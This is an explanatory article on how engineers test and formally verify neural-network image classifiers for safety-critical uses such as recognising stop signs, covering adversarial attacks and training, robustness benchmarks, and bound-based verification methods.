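# Testing and verifying neural-network classifiers in safety-critical systems

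## What has to be shown about a classifier that can cause harm

A neural-network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Manufacturers are building these networks into cars, aircraft and medical equipment, which are safety-critical systems because people can get hurt when they fail. Manufacturers have to show in advance that such products are acceptably safe, and engineers have established methods for doing this with brakes, valves and hand-written software. Those methods work only partly for a component that learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote.

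Take a car with a forward-facing camera and a classifier that sorts each camera frame into one of three classes: stop sign, speed-limit sign, no sign. If the answer is "stop sign", the car brakes. For an image *x* whose correct class is *y*:

- Score: *s*(*x*, *k*) is the number that the network computes for class *k*.
- Classifier: *f*(*x*) = the class *k* with the highest *s*(*x*, *k*).
- Margin: *m*(*x*, *y*) = *s*(*x*, *y*) − max{ *s*(*x*, *k*) : *k* ≠ *y* }, the correct class's lead over its best rival.

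The classifier's answer is right when the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, is positive. Suppose a frame with a stop sign in it scores 4.1 for stop sign, 3.2 for speed limit and 0.5 for no sign. The margin is 0.9, and the car brakes. If dirt on the lens then lowers the stop sign score by 0.5 and raises the speed limit score by 0.5, the margin falls to −0.1. The classifier now reports a speed limit sign, and the car doesn't brake.

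### How engineers show that a system is safe

No machine is perfectly safe, so safety engineers judge machines by their risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report by a committee under George Pappas, defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe once its risk is below what society tolerates, which varies with the setting. For example, people accept more risk from a military flight than from a commercial flight in the same aircraft. Engineers usually get a system below that level through a functional safety assessment, which the report sets out in eight steps. For the stop-sign car, the steps are as follows.

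1. Find the hazards, the states of the system that can lead to harm. Here there are at least two: the car fails to brake at a stop sign, or it brakes hard where there is none.
2. Assess the risk of each hazard from its likelihood and its consequences.
3. Devise a safeguard against each, such as a second sensor or a map of known stop signs.
4. Write safety requirements for the system, its hardware and its software.
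5. Design and build the system to meet them.
6. Verify and validate the result.
7. Maintain the system and monitor it in service.
8. Document all of this, and obtain a certificate where a regulator demands one.

Verification checks that the engineers built the system to its requirements, while validation checks that the system suits its purpose, which includes checking whether the requirements were the right ones. If a car's requirements cover stop signs only in daylight, the car can pass verification and still fail validation, because its owners will also drive at night.

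*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this process to a system similar to the stop-sign car, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and if it finds one, the car brakes. The developers identified two hazards. The first is missing a pedestrian, who is then likely to die, but they judged the driver's control to be high because the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also kill, and they judged the driver's control to be very low.

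They then set targets for the network. It had to reach 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and miss at most 7% within 50 metres. In 99% of runs of five consecutive frames, it could miss any given pedestrian in at most one frame. The last target is by far the strictest. A network that missed a pedestrian in 7% of frames, with each miss independent of the others, would miss two or more frames out of five about 4% of the time, four times what the developers allowed. The developers took the 93% from a worked example in AMLAS, a published method for arguing the safety of machine-learning components, and then tried it out on SMIRK. They did not calculate it from a tolerable level of risk.

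All these targets apply only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system has to work. SMIRK's covers only a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### A specification made of examples

Deriving requirements from hazards, and tests from requirements, depends on a complete description of what each part should do. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, assumes engineers have such a description and can refine it level by level, checking each level against the one above. A training set cannot replace this description, because it is necessarily incomplete and nobody knows how to use it to show that the system always avoids the hazard.

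The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US national manual on traffic signs, specifies what a physical stop sign must look like. It reserves the octagon for stop signs, fixes their colours, requires at least 30 by 30 inches on an ordinary single-lane road and forbids any second message on the face. But a classifier receives pixels, and no manual lists which grids of pixels show an octagon at 60 metres, at dusk, half hidden by a branch. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take 256³⁰⁷² different values, a number with about 7,400 digits.

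So developers supply examples instead. The National Academies committee concludes that a learned component's specification is its data, and that this specification will always be incomplete. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an image between two training images should get an answer between theirs. This assumption can fail, and the network can also learn the wrong features from the examples. One network that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A stop-sign classifier could likewise score well by detecting the post or the junction.

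According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), replacing a written specification with a training set reduces what the specification covers. A written rule applies to a possibly infinite set of inputs, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a training set is finite and may not be representative. Even a representative set may contain few dangerous cases, because those are often rare.

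Salay and colleagues accept that a top-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is complete enough to trace back to a hazard, and that engineers can write careful requirements for the data. They also recommend partial rules. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, the system can reject any "pedestrian" that is. But they doubt that a full rule linking images to the category could exist, since rules capture human categories like "pedestrian" only in part. Stop signs are easier to specify because the law defines the category, leaving only their appearance to a camera undefined.

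If data has to serve as the specification, choosing it becomes a safety decision. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Practice seems to lag behind. In interviews reported in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four practitioners described a lack of guidelines for selecting training data, and six said that requirements for its variety and criteria for its completeness were missing.

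SMIRK's developers were far more systematic, generating 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight pedestrian figures at varying speeds, angles and distances. But the road workers and children in the simulator's catalogue were all male, so a tester using the same catalogue could not find out how the network handles a girl in the road.

### Attack, corruption and distribution shift

An input can differ from the training data because somebody tampered with it, something degraded it, or it came from a different environment.

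Tampering produces an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The best-known case in traffic is a stop sign altered so that a classifier reads it as a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an algorithm, RP₂, that designs such alterations to keep working when physical conditions change. The National Academies explain that because an image has so many pixels, small changes to many of them add up to a large overall change, which an attacker can use to move the image across the boundary between two classes.

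A corruption is an unintended degradation of the input, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. For example, a car approaches a genuine, unaltered stop sign in heavy fog, and its camera records the red octagon as a pinkish smudge.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) permits portable and folding stop signs in emergencies and in temporary traffic control zones. If every training photograph showed a permanent sign on a post, a folding sign would differ from the training data even in a sharp image.

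Usage of "distribution shift" and "corruption" varies. The National Academies illustrate distribution shift with photographs of stop signs in harsh conditions, and fog is indeed a shift for a network trained only in sunshine. "Corruption" is still a useful separate term because testers can create corruptions in software, for example by adding fog to a photograph that already has a label. Blurring a photograph cannot turn a sign on a post into a folding sign on a stand, so testing that change requires new pictures. Attacks are different again, because an attacker searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A low average error rate therefore gives some reassurance about weather but very little about attacks.

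### Trying cases and proving properties

Testing means running the classifier on chosen inputs and checking the answers. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a stated property holds. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, count as formal verification any rigorous method that reasons logically about a system's behaviour and gives theoretical guarantees against specified properties. (In the safety engineer's broader sense, "verification" includes testing.)

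Let *P*(*x*) be a perturbation set, the altered versions of image *x* on which the classifier has to keep its answer. It might contain every image in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a fixed small amount. A tester picks some images *x*′ from *P*(*x*) and checks that the margin *m*(*x*′, *y*) is positive, while a formal verifier tries to prove that it is positive for every *x*′ in *P*(*x*). One failed test disproves the property, but even a million passes don't prove it. A formal proof shows that the property holds, but only for that image and that perturbation set.

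This also works around the missing specification, because nobody has to define what a stop sign looks like. A person has already labelled the photograph, and the property requires only that small changes to it leave the label the same. However, the proof covers only images close to photographs that somebody has already taken, and none of those photographs shows the folding sign.

The National Academies committee finds that existing proof methods handle only highly restrictive classes of change and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to fall back on testing. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and also list scale as a persistent problem, along with limited real-world validation.

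### Accuracy and failure rates

When presenting the National Academies study, Pappas said that people in machine learning may be content with a system that is right 95% or 97% of the time, whereas safety engineers want an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion (Frueh 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Taken at face value, these figures mean that an error rate of 5% is fifty million times too high.

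The two numbers measure different things, although the comparison is a fair picture of two engineering cultures. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly, while aviation's 10⁻⁹ is a rate per flight hour. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on airliner systems from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives 10⁻⁹ as the acceptable order of probability for a catastrophic failure condition, normally one that kills several people. For less severe conditions, the limits are 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. To convert an error rate per image into accidents per hour, an engineer would need to know how often stop signs appear, whether errors come singly or in runs, and what the car does after one misclassified frame.

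The FAA also does not expect any single part to carry the burden. Designers have to assume that each element will fail at some point, however unlikely that is, and no such single failure may be catastrophic. A billionth is a target for the whole arrangement of parts and backups. It would be a mistake, then, to demand 99.9999999% accuracy from a stop-sign classifier, and an equal mistake to accept 97% without asking what catches the other 3%. (Whether anyone could measure so low a rate by testing is a statistical problem of its own.)

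Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the same committee, told Frueh's audience that machine-learning researchers have mostly pursued average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. A classifier that is right 97% of the time may make all its errors after dark, so someone who drives home from a night shift would face an error rate higher than 3%.

### Two questions

Evidence about a classifier may not show how a car that uses one will behave. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide signs from a network, by driving four recent car models past the altered signs at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. In the original papers, the attacks had worked on networks they were not designed for 51.6% of the time on average. On the cars, the attacks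 had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car model, they worked on every run.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. Once three of the four car models had detected a sign, they kept it in memory until the car had passed the spot, even when the testers hid the sign for a full minute. To fool such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment of the approach. The explanation is plausible but does not fit all of their results, because the one car they fooled had this memory and the one car without it resisted every sticker. The result for the network was a poor guide to the vehicle's behavior, and the researchers, testing from outside, could only partly work out why. Test results for a classifier can also make a vehicle look safer than it is, since a car whose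 classifier has excellent results can still brake too late.

The other question is whether the three kinds of test can be combined. Researchers mostly measure resistance to attack, tolerance of corruption and performance under distribution shift separately, on different images and with different scores. On the road, all three problems can occur at once. A folding stop sign at a roadworks can have a sticker on it and stand in the rain, and a safety engineer then has to judge from three separate scores whether the car will brake.

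## Testing with deliberate attacks

In an adversarial test, the tester searches a photograph's perturbation set *P*(*x*) for the altered version that the classifier handles worst. The search needs a number that rises as the answer gets worse. Testers usually take the loss, the measure of error that the training procedure works to reduce. The most common loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability:

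*L*(*x*, *y*) = −log( exp *s*(*x*, *y*) / Σₖ exp *s*(*x*, *k*) )

The loss is 0.36 for the frame that the classifier scores 4.1 for stop sign, 3.2 for speed limit and 0.5 for no sign. It rises to 0.77 when dirt on the lens changes the first two scores to 3.6 and 3.7. An adversarial test searches *P*(*x*) for the image *x*′ with the highest loss *L*(*x*′, *y*). The classifier's robust accuracy under that attack is the share of test photographs it still gets right after this search.

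### Projected gradient descent

Most published tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and limit changes to 8/255 per pixel. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each number can go up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 200, for example, can become anything from 192 to 208. Researchers write this as an ℓ∞ limit, because the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. All 3,072 values in an image can change at once, and each has up to 17 options. The perturbation set can therefore contain 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with about 3,780 digits, which is too many to test individually.

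In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for a search called projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from the photograph plus a small random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, this gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the value rose.
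3. Take a step. Raise each value by a fixed amount, such as 2, where the gradient is positive, and lower it by the same amount where the gradient is negative.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any value that has moved more than 8 from the original returns to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, perhaps 20 times, and then check the classifier's answer.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection:

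*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign ∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*) )

Suppose a red value is 200 in the photograph and 203 after the random start. Three upward steps take it to 209, and the projection puts it back to 208. (The procedure climbs the loss. The word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

PGD needs the network's parameters to compute the gradient, which makes it a "white-box" attack. An attacker without them can train a similar network, attack that, and try the altered images on the original, but this works less well. Seven steps of PGD with full access cut the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks to 50.0%, while images made on a separately trained copy cut it to 64.2%.

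### Why a failed attack proves nothing

When an attack fails, either no harmful image exists or the search missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the classifier, so it is an upper bound on the true value.

Mądry and colleagues measured lower accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network as the search improved: 56.1% with a single large step, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. They argued that better gradient-based attacks would not get much further. For several individual images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the searches all ended at similar losses. They accepted that an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist.

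Their argument depends on the gradient being useful for finding harmful images. Many proposed defences appeared to work only because they made the gradient useless for this, which researchers call gradient masking. *REGroup* (2020) describes three forms, in which the defence shrinks the gradient to almost nothing, removes it, or adds noise to it. The harmful images still exist, but a search that follows the gradient no longer finds them.

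Developers can mask gradients by accident. If a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, its answers stay the same. But the correct class's probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD can't use it to find an attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this effect in a published network. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

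One check for masking is to allow very large changes to the input. If every value can move by more than half its range, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy when each value could change by up to 0.7 of its range. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) turns this argument into a routine test, and adds that a robust network should not lose much accuracy when the tester switches to a stronger attack.

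### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, according to Croce and Hein, stronger or better-adapted attacks had broken most of the defences that researchers had proposed. Guidelines for testing existed, but papers that tried to follow them still got it wrong, partly because testers had to tune the attack by hand for each new defence. Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

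- The first is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the limit. When fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or progress has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far.
- The second runs the same search on a different loss, based on the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the stop-sign frame this is −0.9/3.6 = −0.25, and it stays at −0.25 if the network multiplies its scores by 1,000.
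- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that help.

A photograph counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. (AutoAttack aims the second attack at particular wrong classes, with a formula that uses the four highest scores. A tester would have to adapt it for the stop-sign classifier, which has only three classes.)

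Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. All but one had lower accuracy under attack than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One network fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The first attack in AutoAttack had left that network at 89.48%, so a tester who ran only that attack would have wrongly concluded that the network was highly robust.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every entry, using the same images and perturbation limit. Its organisers, who include Croce and Hein, count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and say it is still unclear which approaches work. They restrict the kinds of network they accept because some designs defeat standard attacks without being more robust.

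A fixed test encourages designs that happen to beat it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several networks whose accuracy was close to zero under adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. RobustBench therefore also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, and Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum.

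### Adversarial training and its cost

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. For each batch of training photographs, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, then trains the network on the altered images with the original labels. Formally, the developer looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of the worst-case loss:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (*x*, *y*), of max{ *L*(*x*′, *y*) : *x*′ in *P*(*x*) }

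Adversarial training uses an attack to find input changes that maximise the loss, and adjusts the network's weights to minimise that loss. Since projected gradient descent (PGD) only approximates the maximum, adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, and the trained network needs testing like any other.

Running an attack inside every training step takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with ten steps of PGD, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual. Single-step attacks take much less, but a network trained on them can learn to resist the single step while remaining defenceless against PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that fails in this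 way in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, a small network reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack in all four runs, though slower multi-step training still did better.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' larger network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

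An experiment on medical images suggests why. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) altered training images slightly so that a network misread each as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with those wrong classes. A specialist would see normal images with nonsense labels. Yet a new network trained only on this set scored 59.24% on genuine tissue images with their true labels, where guessing would score 11%. It could only have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had introduced. Such patterns carry real information about the class, but tiny changes to an image can reverse them. Adversarial training makes a network less vulnerable to such changes by teaching it to ignore these patterns, but the network then loses the information they carry.

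On the same tissue images, adversarial training cut clean accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. Both figures are averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy across five kinds of medical image, while the ordinary networks fell to nearly zero.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Under the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, the robust networks averaged 7.6 percentage points lower. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the difference was 17.5 points. Bunzel had no ordinary version of about half of the networks and used a related design instead, but on CIFAR-10 the exact matches gave nearly the same result, 7.9 points.

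Trading accuracy on ordinary inputs for robustness to attacks is awkward for a safety engineer. A car reads ordinary signs every day and may never encounter an attacker, and a hospital would have to consider sabotage a serious threat to justify losing twelve points of accuracy on tissue samples. Adversarial training may also have a less visible drawback. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that several methods raise robust accuracy but make the network's confidence a worse guide to its mistakes, which matters if the car relies on low confidence to trigger a fallback.

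### The record on CIFAR-10 and its predicted ceiling

Under AutoAttack, one of Mądry and colleagues' networks had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. By 2023 the record had reached 71.07%, and the National Academies committee described the state of the field as not much more than 70%. That was still roughly right in July 2026, when Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard and the top entry had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best ordinary network gets 99.5% of the unaltered photographs right, so the most robust network makes about thirteen times as many errors on them, although part of that gap comes from differences in design.

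Two groups produced this entry. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the underlying network, which scored 73.71% on its own. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and used 300 million artificial photographs, which they generated because CIFAR-10 is far too small. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then modified the trained network. Their method replaces any internal signal close to its training-set average with that average, which discards small variations that an attacker could use. This needs only one pass through the training data, which took under two minutes on two somewhat smaller networks.

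The last 1.57 points are less trustworthy than the 73.71% they add to. The method flattens a band of signal values, so small changes to a signal within that band have no effect and the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They report that it also helps against attacks that don't use gradients, and that an adaptive attack removed only a little of the benefit, but they ran the adaptive attack on a much smaller network.

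Could more computing power close the rest of the gap? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict this by training networks of eight sizes on artificial data sets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect artificial data, the main one reduces to:

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are estimated constants (this α is unrelated to PGD's step size). As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and *E* remains. *E* corresponds to an accuracy ceiling of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

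Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network, to find out what the last 10% consisted of. They judged 727 of them invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognisable, and others plainly showed the wrong thing, such as a "horse" that people also took for another animal. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average score would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The panel was small and hardly neutral, and the agreement between the two figures may be partly luck. But the invalid images are a problem for the benchmark, because a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what such a small photograph shows, and the classifier is then marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

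Progress since that study has been slow, as it predicted. The leaderboard's newest network dates from 2024. In a 2025 result not listed there, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a different type of network and trained it for five times as many rounds as the 2023 record-holder. Its clean accuracy of 95.76% is about two points higher than the top entry's, so the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness may be shrinking faster than robustness is improving. These results are too far below the 90% ceiling to test it. Bartoldson and colleagues also derived that ceiling from a single family of networks, and it might be different for another family.

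### Whether small changes are the right test

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers had adopted the small-change rule without asking what real attackers want or can do. Few attackers need their changes to be imperceptible. Somebody who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind and lorries also knock them down.

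The 8/255 limit also fits the stop-sign car badly because, to change every pixel by a precise small amount, an attacker would need access to the image after the camera has taken it. Someone with that much access to the car's computer could probably do more harm in other ways. A sticker, by contrast, changes a few pixels by far more than 8 and leaves the rest alone. A network that scores well under one kind of limit may not score well under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) re-tested ten RobustBench networks with limits on the total change to the image as well as on the largest change to any value, and reports failures that tests with a single kind of limit miss.

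Small-change attacks reveal a worst case that random tests miss. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in an image can change by at most 8, that a change of 8 in any one value shifts the classifier's margin by one unit, and that these effects add up. An attacker who moves every value by 8 in the harmful direction shifts the margin by 3,072 units. If a tester instead moves each value by a uniformly random amount between −8 and 8, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is √(3,072/3) = 32 units. The attack is therefore 96 times as strong as typical random noise within the same limit, and a tester could add random noise for a lifetime without coming near it. Real networks are not this simple, but the comparison explains how a network can be unaffected by faint noise and still fail on nearly every image under attack.

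This reply justifies the test, but not everything people have used it for. An adversarial example within 8/255 of a correctly classified photograph shows that the smoothness assumption (similar images get similar answers) is false for that network, which is worth knowing even if nobody ever attacks it. But by the same arithmetic, ordinary noise will almost never produce such an image, so robust accuracy is a poor estimate of how often a classifier will fail in normal use. It also doesn't measure security against stickers or toppled signs.

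Gilmer and colleagues object to the choice of perturbation set, and PGD can search other sets. Mądry and colleagues also called for better definitions of which images count as similar. For the stop-sign car, a tester could let a sticker-sized patch of the sign take any colour and forbid changes everywhere else. The projection step would then reset every pixel outside the patch, and the rest of the search would stay the same. However, a real sticker would also have to keep fooling the classifier as the car approached.

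## Proving that no small change alters the answer

An attack searches for a harmful image, whereas a verifier is a program that tries to prove that none exists. For a photograph *x* with correct class *y* and perturbation set *P*(*x*), the verification problem is to decide whether

min{ *m*(*x*′, *y*) : *x*′ in *P*(*x*) } > 0

The margin has to stay positive for every permitted version of the photograph. The exact minimum is usually too hard to compute, so verifiers compute a lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below. If the lower bound is positive, the classifier gives the same answer on the whole set. If an attack finds an image with a negative margin, the property is false. If the bound is −0.5 and the best attack only gets the margin down to 0.3, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

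Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs for which a verifier proves that the network answers correctly over the whole perturbation set. For a given network and perturbation limit, the share that is truly safe is at least the certified accuracy and at most the robust accuracy measured under an attack.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. Soundness alone is cheap, since a program that always answers "unknown" has it. (Bugs and rounding errors can also make a verifier unsound in practice.)

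### Why exact answers can take so long

A neural network alternates between weighted sums and a nonlinear function. In most networks that researchers verify, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off. If the state of every unit were fixed, the scores would be weighted sums of the pixel values, and the smallest margin would be easy to compute. But changes to the image can switch units on and off, and *n* units that can switch allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

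Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone who has an altered image that changes the network's answer can confirm this quickly by running the network on it, but deciding whether such an image exists is as hard as a large family of difficult puzzles. One of these is 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can represent this condition, because ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up one such unit per condition outputs zero exactly when the values satisfy the whole list. (Extra units rule out in-between values such as 0.5.) A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists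 believe no program can do.

This result concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that any particular photograph of a stop sign is hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers that includes 100 of these puzzles written as networks. The largest have 100 variables and so about 10³⁰ combinations of values. Four of the thirteen competing tools solved all 100 puzzles, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. But developers have no guarantee that a verifier will finish in reasonable time on the next network they train.

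### Three ways to bound a small network

One example is a network with a single input *x* between −1 and 1, such as the brightness of a pixel. It has two units, *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), and its margin is 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂. The two units add up to the absolute value of *x*, so the smallest margin is 0.5, at either end of the range. A verifier has to work from the individual units instead of this sum.

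- Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value of each unit. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This proves nothing. The calculation assumes that both units reach 1 together, although *h*₁ needs *x* = 1 for this and *h*₂ needs *x* = −1.
- Linear bounds keep each unit's connection to the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − (*x* + 1)/2 − (1 − *x*)/2. The *x* terms cancel and leave 0.5, which proves the property.
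- Splitting divides the range at *x* = 0. On the right half *h*₂ is zero and *h*₁ is at most 1, and on the left half it is the other way round. The margin is at least 0.5 on each half, so even interval bounds now succeed.

For a unit whose input *z* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the upper bound is the line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). Any line α*z* with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the choice of slope can decide whether the proof works. Suppose the margin is 0.1 + *h*₁ + *h*₂, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the outputs of units with inputs *x* and −*x*, and *x* can be as low as −1. With slope 1 for *h*₁ and slope 0 for *h*₂, the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 + *x*, which drops to −0.9. With equal slopes, the *x* terms cancel and the bound is 0.1.

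The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent to find a better bound, much as an attack uses the gradient to find a worse image. In a network with many layers, it starts from the margin and replaces units with lines, layer by layer, until only pixel values remain. The result is easy to minimise by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the total.

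### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are often too loose. Take two pixels *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, with *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and a margin of 2.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂. The smallest margin is again 0.5. But the linear upper bounds on the two units add up to *x*₁ + 2, which can be as high as 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem only where it has to:

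1. Suppose *h*₁ is off. The other unit is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, and this case is finished.
2. Suppose *h*₁ is on, so that it equals *x*₁ + *x*₂. With the linear bound for *h*₂, the total is at most 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 1. This can still reach 3, so this case needs another split.
3. With *h*₁ on and *h*₂ off, the total is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at most 2. With both on, it is 2*x*₁, also at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5 either way, which completes the proof.

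The two units have four combinations of states, but the proof needed only three cases. In a large network, far more cases can be skipped, because a positive bound on one branch proves that the answer stays the same for every combination within it.

On an image classifier, a verifier usually begins with an attack such as projected gradient descent, since a single harmful image disproves robustness. If the attack fails, the verifier computes linear bounds and lists the units that could still be on or off. It splits one of these units into its on and off cases, bounds each case, and repeats until every branch has a positive bound, it finds a harmful image, or time runs out. Units that can't change state within *P*(*x*) need no split, so small perturbation limits make proofs much easier. α,β-CROWN processes many branches at once on a graphics processor. The β in its name refers to multipliers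 that build conditions such as "this unit is on" into the linear bound, which avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each branch.

These methods have become much faster on small networks. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked its properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per question, and three tools answered all 186.

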